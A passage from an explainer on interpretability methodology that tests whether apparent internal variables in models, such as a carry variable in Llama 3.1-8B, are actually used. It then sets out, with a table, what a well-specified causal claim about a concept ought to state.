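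A second case is harder to dismiss because the variable is plausible. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly and might use a variable for carrying a one. With the same kind of map, the researchers could remove the supposed carry in 27 + 64 and change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two relevant dimensions from the activations, the model still solved 98.8% of the problems, down from 99.1%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but most likely the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to carry.

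The two cases need different checks. Changing the concept in the input reveals that the "wine glass" variable is false, because the answer stays "no" when a real glass is removed. The same check would not reveal the false carry variable, since changing the digits so that no carry is needed does change the sum. A better test in that case is to remove the supposed variable and see whether the model can still do the task.

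### What a well-specified claim states

"Wine glasses make the model output 'restaurant'" leaves most of these questions open. A more complete claim, with invented figures, would be: "We asked the model 'Is this a restaurant?' about 400 photographs of laid tables, half of them in restaurants. Replacing a full wine glass with bare tablecloth lowered the average probability of 'yes' from 0.60 to 0.50. Only the glass's shadow and reflection also changed."

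| What to state | In the example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | A full wine glass, replaced with bare tablecloth | An empty glass, or a tumbler as the replacement, may give another result |
| Population | Photographs of laid tables, half in restaurants | The effect may differ between settings, or disappear where other cues are enough |
| Prompt | "Is this a restaurant?" | A different question, or a mention of a glass, may change the effect |
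| Outcome | Probability of "yes", as a difference | Log-odds or the written answer may rank concepts differently |
| Held fixed | Everything except the shadow and reflection | This determines which direct or total effect the number describes |

A causal claim about a concept should name the exact model, because an update can change the effect. For a social category, the claim should name the components that the researcher changed, so "a feminine face with the same hair and clothes" is more precise than "female". If several concepts changed together, the claim should include their joint effect as well as any individual effects. A claim about an internal variable should specify the layer, the type of map, the inputs used to fit the map, and the results on different inputs.
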